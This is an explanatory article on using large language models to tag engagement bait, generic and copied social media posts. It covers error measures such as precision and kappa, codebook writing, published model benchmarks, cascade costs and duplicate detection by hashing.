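# Using large language models to tag low-quality and manipulative social media posts: what they can flag and how often they are wrong

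## What quality tags are and how their errors are counted

A quality tag assigns a social media post to a low-value or manipulative category, such as "copied", "engagement bait" or "generic AI text". Platforms use these tags to label posts, show them to fewer people, or let readers filter them out. For years the tags came from purpose-built classifiers, which are programs that engineers train on large sets of hand-labelled posts to recognise particular categories. Since 2023, developers have also been able to give a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, a written definition and a post, and ask whether the post fits. This makes a new tag easy to set up, but measuring how often it is wrong still requires people to check a sample of posts and calculate the error rate.

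### Low quality and forbidden are different things

Every large platform removes posts that break its rules, such as threats, fraud or sexual images of children. Quality tagging differs from this in ways that matter for counting mistakes, although both involve acting on a post after a machine has processed it.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has separate written policies for banned posts and low-quality ones. Its Community Standards set out what nobody may post. *Types of Content We Demote* introduces a separate list of posts that the company considers "problematic or low quality" and shows to fewer people without deleting them, which Meta calls demotion. How far a post drops depends partly on the system's confidence in its prediction and partly on how often the poster has broken the rules before. Someone whose post gets a quality tag has usually broken no law or platform rule.

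Quality categories are also vaguer than a category such as stolen credit card numbers. Meta's *Engagement Bait* guideline covers posts that explicitly request votes, shares, comments, tags or likes, except where the request serves a specific purpose such as finding a missing person, raising money or sharing a petition. It also exempts posts that ask people to react to show whether they support an issue. Even under this fairly careful definition, "Like if you support our nurses" is hard to classify, because the same words could be meant to show support for a cause or just to collect likes.

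Platforms also add and drop quality categories. According to the change log of its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Meta dropped fourteen in July 2025 alone, including low-quality comments, unoriginal news articles and sensationalist health posts. It added the demotion of pages that post unoriginal videos in December 2021 and removed it in October 2023. A classifier that once tagged such a category correctly can therefore end up applying a definition the platform no longer uses.

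The categories of low-quality and rule-breaking posts overlap. Meta demotes posts that probably break its Community Standards as well as low-quality ones, and spam can belong to either category. But much of the published testing of LLMs as moderators concerns hate speech, harassment and similar abuse, and a good score on those is weak evidence that a model can tag engagement bait accurately.

### What there is to flag

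The posts that quality tags are meant to catch fall into three groups. The examples are invented.

- Copied posts repeat someone else's words, or an old post, as if they were new. An account publishes a stranger's story about finding a lost wedding ring in a loaf of bread, word for word, eight months after the original went round.
- Posts that bait a reaction exist to make people click, comment or get angry. "Only REAL dog lovers will comment YES. 97% won't." This group takes in engagement bait, clickbait (a headline that withholds or exaggerates something to win a click) and ragebait (a post written to provoke anger so that people respond to it).
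- Generic posts could have come from anyone about anything. "Success isn't a destination. It's a mindset. Show up every day and the results will follow. Agree?"

One word in that last example would also earn it an engagement bait tag, so the groups overlap. They also require different evidence. A post's wording is often enough to show bait, but a classifier can only tell that the ring story is a copy by comparing it with other posts. Genericness is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how generic a post must be to get the tag.

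### From hand-trained classifiers to general models

Facebook's feed gave more reach to posts that drew reactions, so people wrote posts whose only purpose was to draw them. In December 2017 Facebook announced that it would start demoting such posts, known as engagement bait. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Facebook's staff reviewed and categorised hundreds of thousands of posts to inform a machine-learning model that could detect several types of bait. Pages that used the tactic repeatedly faced a heavier penalty, which Facebook phased in over several weeks so that publishers could adapt. Requests for help, advice or recommendations were exempt. The first version handled only English, but Facebook had added 22 more languages by late June 2018. It extended the demotion to comments that November and to the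 audio of videos in January 2019. Facebook published its list of the kinds of content it demotes in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021).

The classifiers in OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) were built on its GPT models, but they detected only set kinds of harm, such as sexual, hateful or violent text. A year later, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a general model that follows a platform's own written policy. Experts write the policy and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing their labels. The experts then study the disagreements, clarify the policy's wording and repeat the process. OpenAI said this cut months of policy work to hours, and a spokeswoman told Semafor that some customers were already using GPT-4 this way.

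According to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*, GPT-4 did about as well as people with light training and worse than experienced moderators. The comparison covered categories such as threats, self-harm and graphic violence, and did not show how well the model could spot a clichéd motivational post.

Quality scores from LLMs spread in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, X published code that lets its model Grok attach thirteen annotations to a post, including a "low quality" flag and a "slop score". (AI slop is generic, low-effort content produced with AI.) In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found no definition of either in the release. The code turns all the annotations off by default, and the live setting is not public. In May 2026, X released another service for classifying content. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For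 You" Feed*, the developer Mehmet Aras found that this service also outputs a quality score and a slop score, but he did not find the instructions that produce them.

The same year, LinkedIn announced a classifier that keeps generic posts out of recommendations, The Next Web reported. Substack began offering its users an AI-text detector from the startup Pangram, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). Meta has said it is merging LLMs into its recommendation systems.

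### How a language model returns a tag

An LLM is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To tag a post, a developer gives the model a prompt containing the definition of the category, the post, and an instruction to answer with one item from a fixed list, such as "engagement bait" or "none". The prompt may also include examples and rulings on borderline cases. The model continues the prompt, and ordinary code stores the continuation next to the post as its tag.

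The developer often wants a score as well, in order to set a threshold above which the system flags a post. The score can be the probability that the model assigned to its answer. If the vendor hides those probabilities, the developer can put the same question to the model several times and count the answers, or prompt the model to rate its confidence. Raising the threshold produces fewer flags and usually fewer wrong ones, but more misses.

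The main advantage over the 2017 method is that the developer can change the category by editing its definition, without labeling thousands of posts again. However, running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms therefore tend to keep LLMs for doubtful cases and use smaller models for most posts. The LLM's answer may also change from one run to the next. X's code stores one set of annotations per post, so every reader's feed uses the same verdict, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that an auditor who runs the model again on the same post may get a different verdict.

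### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform has careful people label 1,000 posts as engagement bait or not, following a codebook of written definitions, examples and rulings on borderline cases. It then runs its classifier on the same posts. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Engagement bait | Not engagement bait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
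| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table.

- Prevalence is the share of all posts that belong to the category: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that deserved the flag: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of deserving posts that the classifier flagged: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of innocent posts that the classifier flagged: 20 of 950, or about 2.1%.

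People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, which is a serious mistake. Using this table, a company could correctly say that its classifier leaves almost 98% of innocent posts alone, while a critic could correctly say that one flag in three is wrong. Both are true because there are so many innocent posts that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces a large number of false flags compared with the number of bait posts caught.

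It follows that precision depends on prevalence, even when the classifier itself does not change:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The same classifier is less precise on a feed where only 1% of posts are bait. Of every 1,000 posts, 10 are bait, and the classifier catches 8 of them. It also flags about 21 of the other 990, so precision falls from 67% to 28%. Precision measured on a test set that is half bait is therefore a poor guide to precision on an ordinary feed.

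All of this assumes that the labels in the table's columns are correct, but they come from people who disagree with one another. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the rows of the table were a second person's verdicts instead of a classifier's, the two people would agree on 970 posts, or 97%. But because bait is rare, they would agree on most posts by chance. If one marked 6% of posts at random and the other 5%, both would mark 0.3% of posts and both would pass 89.3%, for a chance agreement of 89.6%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71. That is decent agreement, but much weaker than 97% suggests. When kappa between labellers is low, the "right answers" are unreliable, and so are the precision and recall calculated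 from them.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

The list leaves out accuracy, the most familiar measure, which is the share of all decisions that were correct. Accuracy here is 97% (970 of 1,000), but a program that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a classifier mostly misses violations or mostly flags acceptable posts. *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024), the first version of an article by Tao Huang, cites an experiment in which 86.9% of the mistakes made by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, were missed violations. But Kath and colleagues summarise other tests in which GPT-3.5 too often labelled posts abusive. The model is old, but these conflicting results suggest that the direction of error depends on the task and the data at least as much as on the model, so a developer has to measure it separately for each tag.

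Huang's own objection goes further. The revised article, Huang (2025), in *Content moderation by LLM*, argues that a single accuracy figure lumps together easy cases and hard ones, which need different treatment. Easy cases have an answer that hardly anyone would dispute, and they make up most of what a platform handles. A case can become hard in several ways:

- The context is missing. "William is such a Cheesehead" is a friendly remark about a Green Bay Packers fan to an American rater, and possibly a wartime slur to a Dutch one.
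- The rule is too vague to settle the matter.
- More than one rule applies, and they conflict.
- Following the wording of the rule would defeat its purpose.

A classifier's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on hard posts. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 posts in the invented table are easy and 100 are hard, and that the classifier makes 2 of its 30 mistakes on the easy posts and 28 on the hard ones. Its accuracy is 97% overall, but 99.8% on the easy posts and 72% on the hard ones. A platform could raise the overall figure by improving only on the easy posts, and not on the ones people argue about.

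Huang wants decisions in easy cases to be correct, fast and open to public view. In hard cases, Huang emphasizes giving reasons and letting the affected person contest the outcome, because there is no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. As evidence of such disagreement, Huang notes that 26 of the US Supreme Court's 43 free speech rulings over twenty years drew a dissent. This is weak evidence about ordinary posts, since the Court mostly picks disputes that have already divided lower courts. Huang also argues that a system that is right 99.99% of the time would still be worrying if its few mistakes fell mostly on one minority.

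Huang writes about posts that may break rules, but the argument probably applies more strongly to quality tags, which are defined more loosely and so are likely to have a larger share of hard cases. However, the 2024 version goes too far when it calls accuracy in hard cases "not only impossible, but also irrelevant". A platform that demotes millions of posts will not hold a hearing for each, but it can still measure whether labellers can agree on a category at all. If they cannot, it has good grounds for dropping the tag.

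To tell hard cases from easy ones in advance, Huang suggests using the model's own uncertainty, or sending a post to experts when a human moderator and the model disagree. Both methods catch some hard cases, but they miss any post that the model misreads with full confidence and no person checks. That post is treated as an easy case and keeps the wrong tag.

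## From a written definition to a working classifier

Before building a classifier for engagement bait, a developer has to write down what counts as engagement bait, check that people can apply the definition consistently, and revise it where they can't. Without a definition that people can apply, nobody can tell which of the classifier's tags are wrong, because a language model will return plausible tags even when its prompt contains only the category's name.

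### Writing the codebook entry

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends giving human labellers and the model the same codebook, detailed enough that both could label texts from it with little disagreement. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which covers a model that applies written policies, describes a layout that suits both people and models. Each entry has an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't qualify, and four to six short borderline examples. OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous posts to a person.

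An entry for engagement bait could look like this. The wording and examples are invented, and some of the exclusions come from Meta's guideline.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer 1 if the post is engagement bait, 0 if it is not, and U if these rules do not settle the matter. |
| Inclusion rule | The post asks readers to like, comment, share, tag, follow or vote, and the response has no use except as a reaction. A fixed word, an emoji or a friend's name has no other use. |
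| Exclusions | Answer 0 if the post asks for help, advice or information; if it concerns a missing person or pet, a fundraiser or a petition; if it asks whether people support a named proposal; or if it quotes bait in order to discuss or mock it. |
| Clear examples | 1: "Only REAL dog lovers will comment YES." 0: "Which vet in Leeds is good with nervous dogs?" |
| Borderline ruling | "Like if you support our nurses." Answer 1, because the post names a group that almost everyone supports and no proposal. "Like if you support the nurses' pay claim" gets 0. |
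| Borderline ruling | "Comment GUIDE and I'll send you my budgeting checklist." Answer 1. The reader does get something, but a link in the post would have delivered it without the comment. |

Another platform could reasonably rule the other way on the nurses or the checklist. Either ruling is better than none, because otherwise each labeller will make up their own.

The entry is roughly 300 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads). In OpenAI's early testing, its model did best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, so the entry has room for a few more rulings but not for everything a platform has written on the subject. Meta's moderation policy is 26,298 words long, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026).

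An off-the-shelf spam policy can't replace an entry like this. The sample policy in OpenAI's guide treats "Comment 'YES' to win $500 gift card" as high-risk spam but allows "This tool changes lives", which a tag for generic posts would probably have to cover.

### Labelling a sample and revising the entry

Next, at least three people label the same few hundred posts without discussing them. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) describes this step for posts in online health communities. The labellers labelled a pilot set of 400 posts, met several times to discuss their disagreements, and wrote the resulting rules into the codebook. The text of the prompts then came from the same codebook.

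A purely random sample is inefficient at this stage if the category is rare. If 5% of posts are bait, 400 random posts contain about 20 examples, which is too few to expose the gaps in a definition. The developer can add posts found by searching for phrases like "tag a friend", as long as nobody later uses this enriched sample to estimate precision on the live feed.

Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. For three or more, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha:

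alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance from the overall mix of labels)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, as with kappa. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) measured alpha for 14 concepts from published political science studies. For each concept, Nakamura, Tan and Yean separately labelled 100 texts using the same written instructions, and 13 language models did the same. Human alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning, 0.46 for moral rhetoric and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. The result for emotive rhetoric is a concern for anyone planning to tag ragebait. However, the labellers had no training and never discussed hard cases, so a trained team would probably do better.

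Raw agreement can hide the problem when positive labels are rare. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the labellers agreed on more than 85% of texts even though alpha stayed below 0.45.

Rewriting the entry can help a lot. Nakamura and colleagues revised the entry for one concept, whether a text dealt with an adversary's domestic politics, by adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the human labellers (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since the same three people wrote the revision and relabelled the same texts. But familiarity can't explain why most of the recent models also moved closer to the human labels. Two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

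Models can also help find the posts worth discussing. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early codebook, and looked for the cases where the models disagreed most. Experts labelled some of these cases and explained their reasoning, and a model used the explanations to revise the codebook. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' own labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they used the codebook that two experts had refined in weekly meetings over six months.

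The experts' input was essential. When He and colleagues tried two automatic methods of improving the instructions without expert labels, accuracy fell below that of the unrevised codebook. Searching for disagreement also misses any post that all six models misread in the same way.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends repeating the labelling and re-measuring agreement after each round of changes. New posts are best for this, since labellers remember the rulings on old ones.

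### How human disagreement limits a test

Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are bait, and the person labelling the test set recognises 40 of them but wrongly marks 10 innocent posts as bait. This labeller is right about 98% of the posts. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 50 bait posts, but against these labels it would score 80% for both precision and recall. A classifier that scored 95% on both would be suspect, because it could only do so by reproducing the labeller's mistakes.

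Kappa between this labeller and the perfect classifier would be about 0.79, which most researchers would call good. Two of the researchers in Majumdar and colleagues' study reached a similar kappa, 0.81, when they labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky as safe or unsafe. A third researcher settled their disagreements, which should have removed some of the errors.

Models agree least with human labellers where the labellers agree least with each other. Nakamura and colleagues split their concepts into two groups of seven by how well people agreed. In the group with better agreement, alpha between human labellers averaged 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with the labellers. In the other group, the human average was 0.28 and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. The pattern also held for single texts in the first group, where models matched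 one labeller about 89% of the time when the other two agreed with each other, and 66% when they disagreed.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between a model and an attentive person should not automatically count as the model's error. That seems right for texts that divide people, but the model may still not be good enough to use. If agreement between people has an alpha of only 0.28, readers will often dispute the tags of a model that does as well as people do.

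Moderators on Reddit, who know their communities well, also disagree often. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) and found conflicting decisions in about one case in seven. The researchers then gave six models a community's rules and a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove the comment. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on disputed ones. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each answer, then averages the two results. Guessing would score about 0.5 here.) Most of the 24 communities were political or controversial, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

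*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three reasons a model's output may differ from a label: the model failed to apply a clear rule, the codebook doesn't cover the case, or the label is ambiguous or inconsistent with the codebook. Precision and recall can show where these disagreements cluster, but someone has to read the posts to find out what went wrong.

### When people still disagree

Labellers will disagree on some posts no matter how many times the developer revises the entry. The developer can give these posts the majority's label, record a score, or leave them untagged.

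A majority label is simple, but it makes a two-to-one split look as reliable as a unanimous verdict, which it isn't. In a small example from *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) used software to infer which rule a Reddit moderator had enforced, and three of them checked 100 of its answers by hand. The software was right in all 85 cases where all three agreed, but in only 8 of the 12 they decided by two to one.

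A score records how much labellers disagree. If three of five people call a post bait, it gets 0.6. *PluriHarms* does something similar for harms from AI, with 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, or about 100 per prompt. Scores suit genericness, which is a matter of degree. But they are expensive to collect, and with only five labellers, a post that got 0.6 could easily have got 0.4 from five others.

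If a tag is visible to readers or reduces the author's reach, the safest choice is to leave posts that divide the labellers untagged, because the platform would struggle to defend the tag if the author objected. The developer should still keep these posts in the test set and mark them as unclear. Nakamura and colleagues warn that recording every unclear text as a "no" can raise agreement while distorting what the labels measure. They suggest calculating results twice, first counting all the unclear texts as "no" and then as "yes". If a classifier flags 60 posts, of which 40 are clearly bait, 12 are clearly innocent and 8 divide the labellers, its precision is between 67% and 80%. If the range is too wide to be useful, that is a reason to revise the codebook or drop the tag.

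### Prompting a large model with the codebook

The quickest way to build the classifier is to put the codebook into the prompt of a large general model. Much of the early evidence on this method comes from *Watch Your Language*, by Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and, for each subreddit, 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. The median accuracy was 64%, the median precision 83% and the median recall 40%. Huang took the 86.9% figure for missed violations from this experiment. GPT-3.5 caught 68% of the removed comments in r/movies but only 11% in r/askscience, where moderators often need outside knowledge to judge a comment.

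Half of the test comments were violations, so the 83% precision would not hold on an ordinary feed. Combined with 40% recall, it implies a false positive rate of about 8%. At those rates, if only 5% of posts were violations, precision would fall to about 20%.

Kachwala and colleagues gave newer models a harder test. They paired each comment that a Reddit moderator had publicly faulted with an unreprimanded comment from the same discussion, and asked the model which of the subreddit's rules, if any, each comment broke. Always answering "none" would score 50%, and GPT-5.2 scored 58%. It scored higher on civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%). On rules against low-effort comments, the closest thing in the study to a quality tag, it scored 43%, worse than always answering "none".

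Naming the exact rule a comment breaks is harder than deciding whether to remove it, and comments from the same discussion are harder to tell apart, so these numbers don't show that models got worse after 2023. GPT-5.2 is also no longer the newest model. Still, the result for low-effort comments is a strong reason not to assume that a capable model can apply a vague quality rule.

Majumdar and colleagues tested later models on Bluesky's policy, which covers matters such as pornography, threats and rudeness. On 1,000 random posts, of which people judged 2.7% harmful, the results with the full policy in the prompt were:

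| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 (open) | 42% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 100% | 12% |

The sample had fewer than 30 harmful posts, so the gap in recall between GPT-5.6 and the other two models is two or three posts. The low precision is more informative, since even Gemini 3.5 was wrong in nearly half of its flags. On a set of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, where 84% were harmful, all three models had a precision of 87% or 88%.

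The same study supports putting effort into exclusions. When the prompt gave detailed enforcement rules rather than only short definitions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by up to 25%.

Adding past decisions as examples can help too, but the choice of examples matters. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that adding the labelled texts most similar to the one being classified raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on reports of political violence, while random examples made results worse. On the two tasks with large gains, copying the most common label among the most similar texts, without using a language model, recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement. But in the Bluesky study, similar examples made models flag too much, probably because they were drawn from posts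 that Bluesky had moderated and only ten safe posts. The best kind of example matched the full written policy for Gemini 3.5 but cost 2.7 times as much, and for GPT-5.6 it cost 32 times as much.

A model can score well without following the codebook, because the category names already suggest answers. Mishra and colleagues tested this by swapping the categories' definitions but not their names, as if a codebook listed the definition of "rally" under "march". On reports of protests, Mistral-7B's answers fitted the original meaning of the name 56% of the time and the definition in the prompt only 11% of the time. Further training on labelled examples increased the influence of the original meaning. The models were small and fairly old, and swapping whole definitions is a more drastic change than adding an exception to one, such as an exception for lost dogs.

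A developer can test whether an exclusion works by writing twenty posts that would count as bait without it, such as appeals to share a picture of a lost dog, and running them with and without the exclusion in the prompt. If the answers don't change, the exclusion has no effect.

### Open models built to apply a supplied policy

Some developers have trained models specifically for this job. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that anyone can download and run. Each model takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends them where policies change quickly, where a developer has too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, and where a good explanation matters more than a fast answer.

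OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model received several policies at once and an answer counted only if it was right on all of them. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much bigger general model. The general model from which OpenAI built the larger one scored 32.5%, so the special training helped considerably. On an older moderation test set, that general model had an F1 of 80.4%, and both safeguard models had 82.9%. All of these tests used safety policies, so they don't measure how well the models would tag engagement bait.

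Mistral trained its model Shieldstral to apply whatever policy a developer supplies. When Majumdar and colleagues tested it with Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of random posts, and only 7% of those flags were right. An ordinary Mistral model flagged 10% of posts, and 22% of those flags were right. Majumdar and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. It makes sense to run a specialised model and a general one on the same labelled posts before choosing. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares its own system with several other candidates: gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and general open models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Qwen.

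### What to show the model besides the text

A classifier may need more than a post's text. "Comment YES" is bait on a page with a million followers, but in a group of twelve volunteers it may be how people sign up for Saturday's litter pick. The words "type AMEN" may appear only in a picture. A gift card offer is more suspicious if the account has posted it forty times that day.

Giving the model more context has so far helped only slightly. In Kachwala and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when given only the comment and the subreddit's rules. Adding the earlier discussion brought the score to 56.2%, the post that started the discussion to 57.3%, and labels showing who had written what to 57.7%. Images made no difference. The gains may be small because the context didn't matter in most cases or because the model used it poorly, but the scores alone don't show which.

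Majumdar and colleagues included images but judged each Bluesky post in isolation, and they list the missing context as a limitation. Whether a reply is rude may depend on the rest of the conversation, and harmful material may be on a linked page rather than in the post. Detecting spam requires seeing activity across the platform.

Human labellers should see exactly what the model sees. If they can open the thread and the model gets only the text, errors caused by missing information will be counted as bad judgement. A model that sees an account's history may also tag an innocent post because its author has posted bait before. The developer can measure this effect by running the model on the same posts with and without the history.

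### How wording and model choice change the results

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how using labels from language models affects researchers' statistical findings. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, using several versions of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Compared with the conclusions from human labels, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models and half were wrong with small models.

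Baumann and colleagues call this "LLM hacking" because a researcher can exploit it on purpose. By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. In accidental cases, prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, the model's labelling performance for 8% and the task for 21%. The risk was no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed well, so their agreement doesn't guarantee safe results from a model.

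The study is about research findings and doesn't give an error rate for individual tags. But a platform draws the same kind of conclusion when it announces that bait has fallen by a tenth since it introduced a penalty. If the platform changed the model or the prompt in the meantime, that change alone might explain the fall.

A model update can change a classifier's results substantially. When Kumar and colleagues ran the same prompts and comments through the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, median recall dropped from 63% to 40%, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. Changing the prompt made little difference in the three subreddits where they tried it.

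Majumdar and colleagues also found that models were fairly consistent, with 95% to 96% of decisions staying the same however much of the policy the prompt included. But when only about 3% of posts are harmful, changing 4% of decisions can double or halve the number of flags. Overall stability is therefore as misleading as overall accuracy when a category is rare. A developer should keep the same model version where the vendor allows it, and rerun the labelled test set after every change to the model or the prompt.

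### Training a small model on a large model's labels

To avoid running a large model on every post, developers can have it label tens of thousands of posts once and train a small classifier on those labels. The small classifier doesn't need the codebook, so its input is much shorter.

Kath and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Horych on media bias, which is closer to a quality category than hate speech is. Three language models labelled 48,330 texts by majority vote. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, and outscored the labelling models by 5% to 9% on a standard measure of classification quality. The classifiers can outscore those models because voting removes some of each model's individual mistakes and training on many examples smooths out others. Mistakes that all three models share will probably remain.

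The main drawback of a small classifier is that editing the codebook has no effect on it until the developer relabels the posts and trains it again. Human labels are also still worth having, because OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) made small models more flexible by training them to match posts to written rules, using data from Reddit and the similar network Lemmy. The models beat earlier systems and worked on communities and rules that were not in the training data.

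### Cascades and what they save

A cascade runs a small classifier on every post, then uses a large model to judge only the posts the classifier passes on. OpenAI does this internally for risks such as self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and a slower reasoning model then examines it. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one small model that can do both jobs, with a fast mode for initial filtering and a reasoning mode that applies a custom policy.

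The initial filter should select posts for further checking, and should tag posts itself only where tests show that it is reliable. Otherwise people will have to correct its mistakes, as they do with Reddit's keyword bots. In 87% of the disputed cases that Alipour and colleagues examined, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore what the bot had removed. One bot removed a harmless comment about body fat because it contained the word "europoor", which was on a list meant to catch racism.

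A cascade also needs a way to recognise doubtful posts. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice with a probability and don't generate text. In several tests, Jev's confidence was useful for deciding which cases to send to people, although it didn't always match how often Jev was right. Laya's was less useful. A developer therefore has to check a model's confidence on labelled posts for each tag.

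The model has to read the codebook with every post, so a 500-token codebook and a 100-token post come to 600 tokens. For a platform that receives 500 million posts a day, that would be 300 billion tokens, which would cost $30,000 a day at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million. At 300 tokens per post, the cost would be $15,000 a day.

The strongest models cost far more. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $17 and $63 to label their 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6, depending on how much of the policy they included, and between $26 and $49 with Gemini 3.5. That is roughly 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post. The table applies GPT-5.6's costs to the imaginary platform and includes $5,000 a day for a small classifier that reads 100 tokens per post at the illustrative price.

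| Set-up | Posts sent to the large model each day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Large model on every post, full policy | 500 million | $7.9 million |
| Large model on every post, short definitions only | 500 million | $2.1 million |
| Cascade that sends on 10% of posts, full policy | 50 million | $790,000 |
| Cascade that sends on 2% of posts, full policy | 10 million | $160,000 |

The cascades save 90% and 98% of the cost of running the full policy on every post. A platform could pay less than any of these figures, since many of the Bluesky posts had images, a single tag needs a much shorter policy, and large customers can negotiate. It could also run an open model instead, but that would take substantial computing power. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so keeping up with 500 million posts a day would take about 7,100 copies running around the clock, or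 about 140 with a cascade that sends on 2% of posts.

The share of posts that the small classifier needs to send to the large model depends on how common the category is. If 5% of posts are bait, a small classifier that sends on only 2% of posts must either miss most of the bait or tag the obvious cases itself. Both models also miss some bait, so if the small classifier sends on 95% of it and the large model recognises 80% of what it receives, the cascade catches 76%. The platform will not notice the bait that the small classifier misses unless it also has people check a random sample of the posts that classifier dismissed.

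## Reposts and copied posts

A capable language model with a codebook may be able to recognise bait, but it can't show that a post is a copy. It might recognise a famous joke from its training data, but not a small account's story about a wedding ring in a loaf of bread. To find copies, the platform has to store earlier posts and search them whenever a new one arrives. The model is useful only after the search has found an earlier post to compare with the new one.

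### Ways of repeating a post

Each way of repeating a post calls for a different kind of search. The examples are invented.

| Kind of repetition | Example | How a platform can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Repost button | A reader taps "repost", and the story appears under its author's name | The platform's own records |
| Verbatim copy | An account pastes the story as its own | Exact hashing |
| Light rewrite | "Wedding ring" becomes "gold ring" | Overlap of word sequences |
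| Paraphrase | The same story in new words | Embeddings |
| Re-uploaded image or video | An account downloads a video, adds a border and uploads it | Perceptual hashing |
| One message from many accounts | Sixty accounts praise a phone case in identical words within ten minutes | Text matching, plus the timing and history of the accounts |

A post shared with the repost button should never get a "copied" tag. Instagram (2026) recommends that accounts share other people's work by reposting it, because the original creator gets the credit.

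### Matching words

Exact hashing is the method that needs the least computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and two different texts almost never share one. The platform stores the fingerprints in a table and looks up each new post there, which stays fast even with billions of entries. Developers usually remove capitals, punctuation, emoji and links first, because a single extra full stop would change the fingerprint. The method still misses copies in which even one word has been changed.

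To catch light rewrites, a program can split each post into overlapping sequences of words and count how many sequences two posts share. Take these two posts:

- "I found a wedding ring in a loaf of bread today"
- "I found a gold ring in a loaf of bread today"

Each has 11 words and so nine sequences of three words, starting with "I found a". The changed word appears in three of the nine, which leaves six that both posts contain. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different sequences in the two posts together:

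Jaccard similarity = 6 / (9 + 9 − 6) = 6 / 12 = 0.5

In a 100-word post, changing one word in the middle would lower the similarity to about 0.94. A threshold that works for long posts will therefore miss lightly edited short ones.

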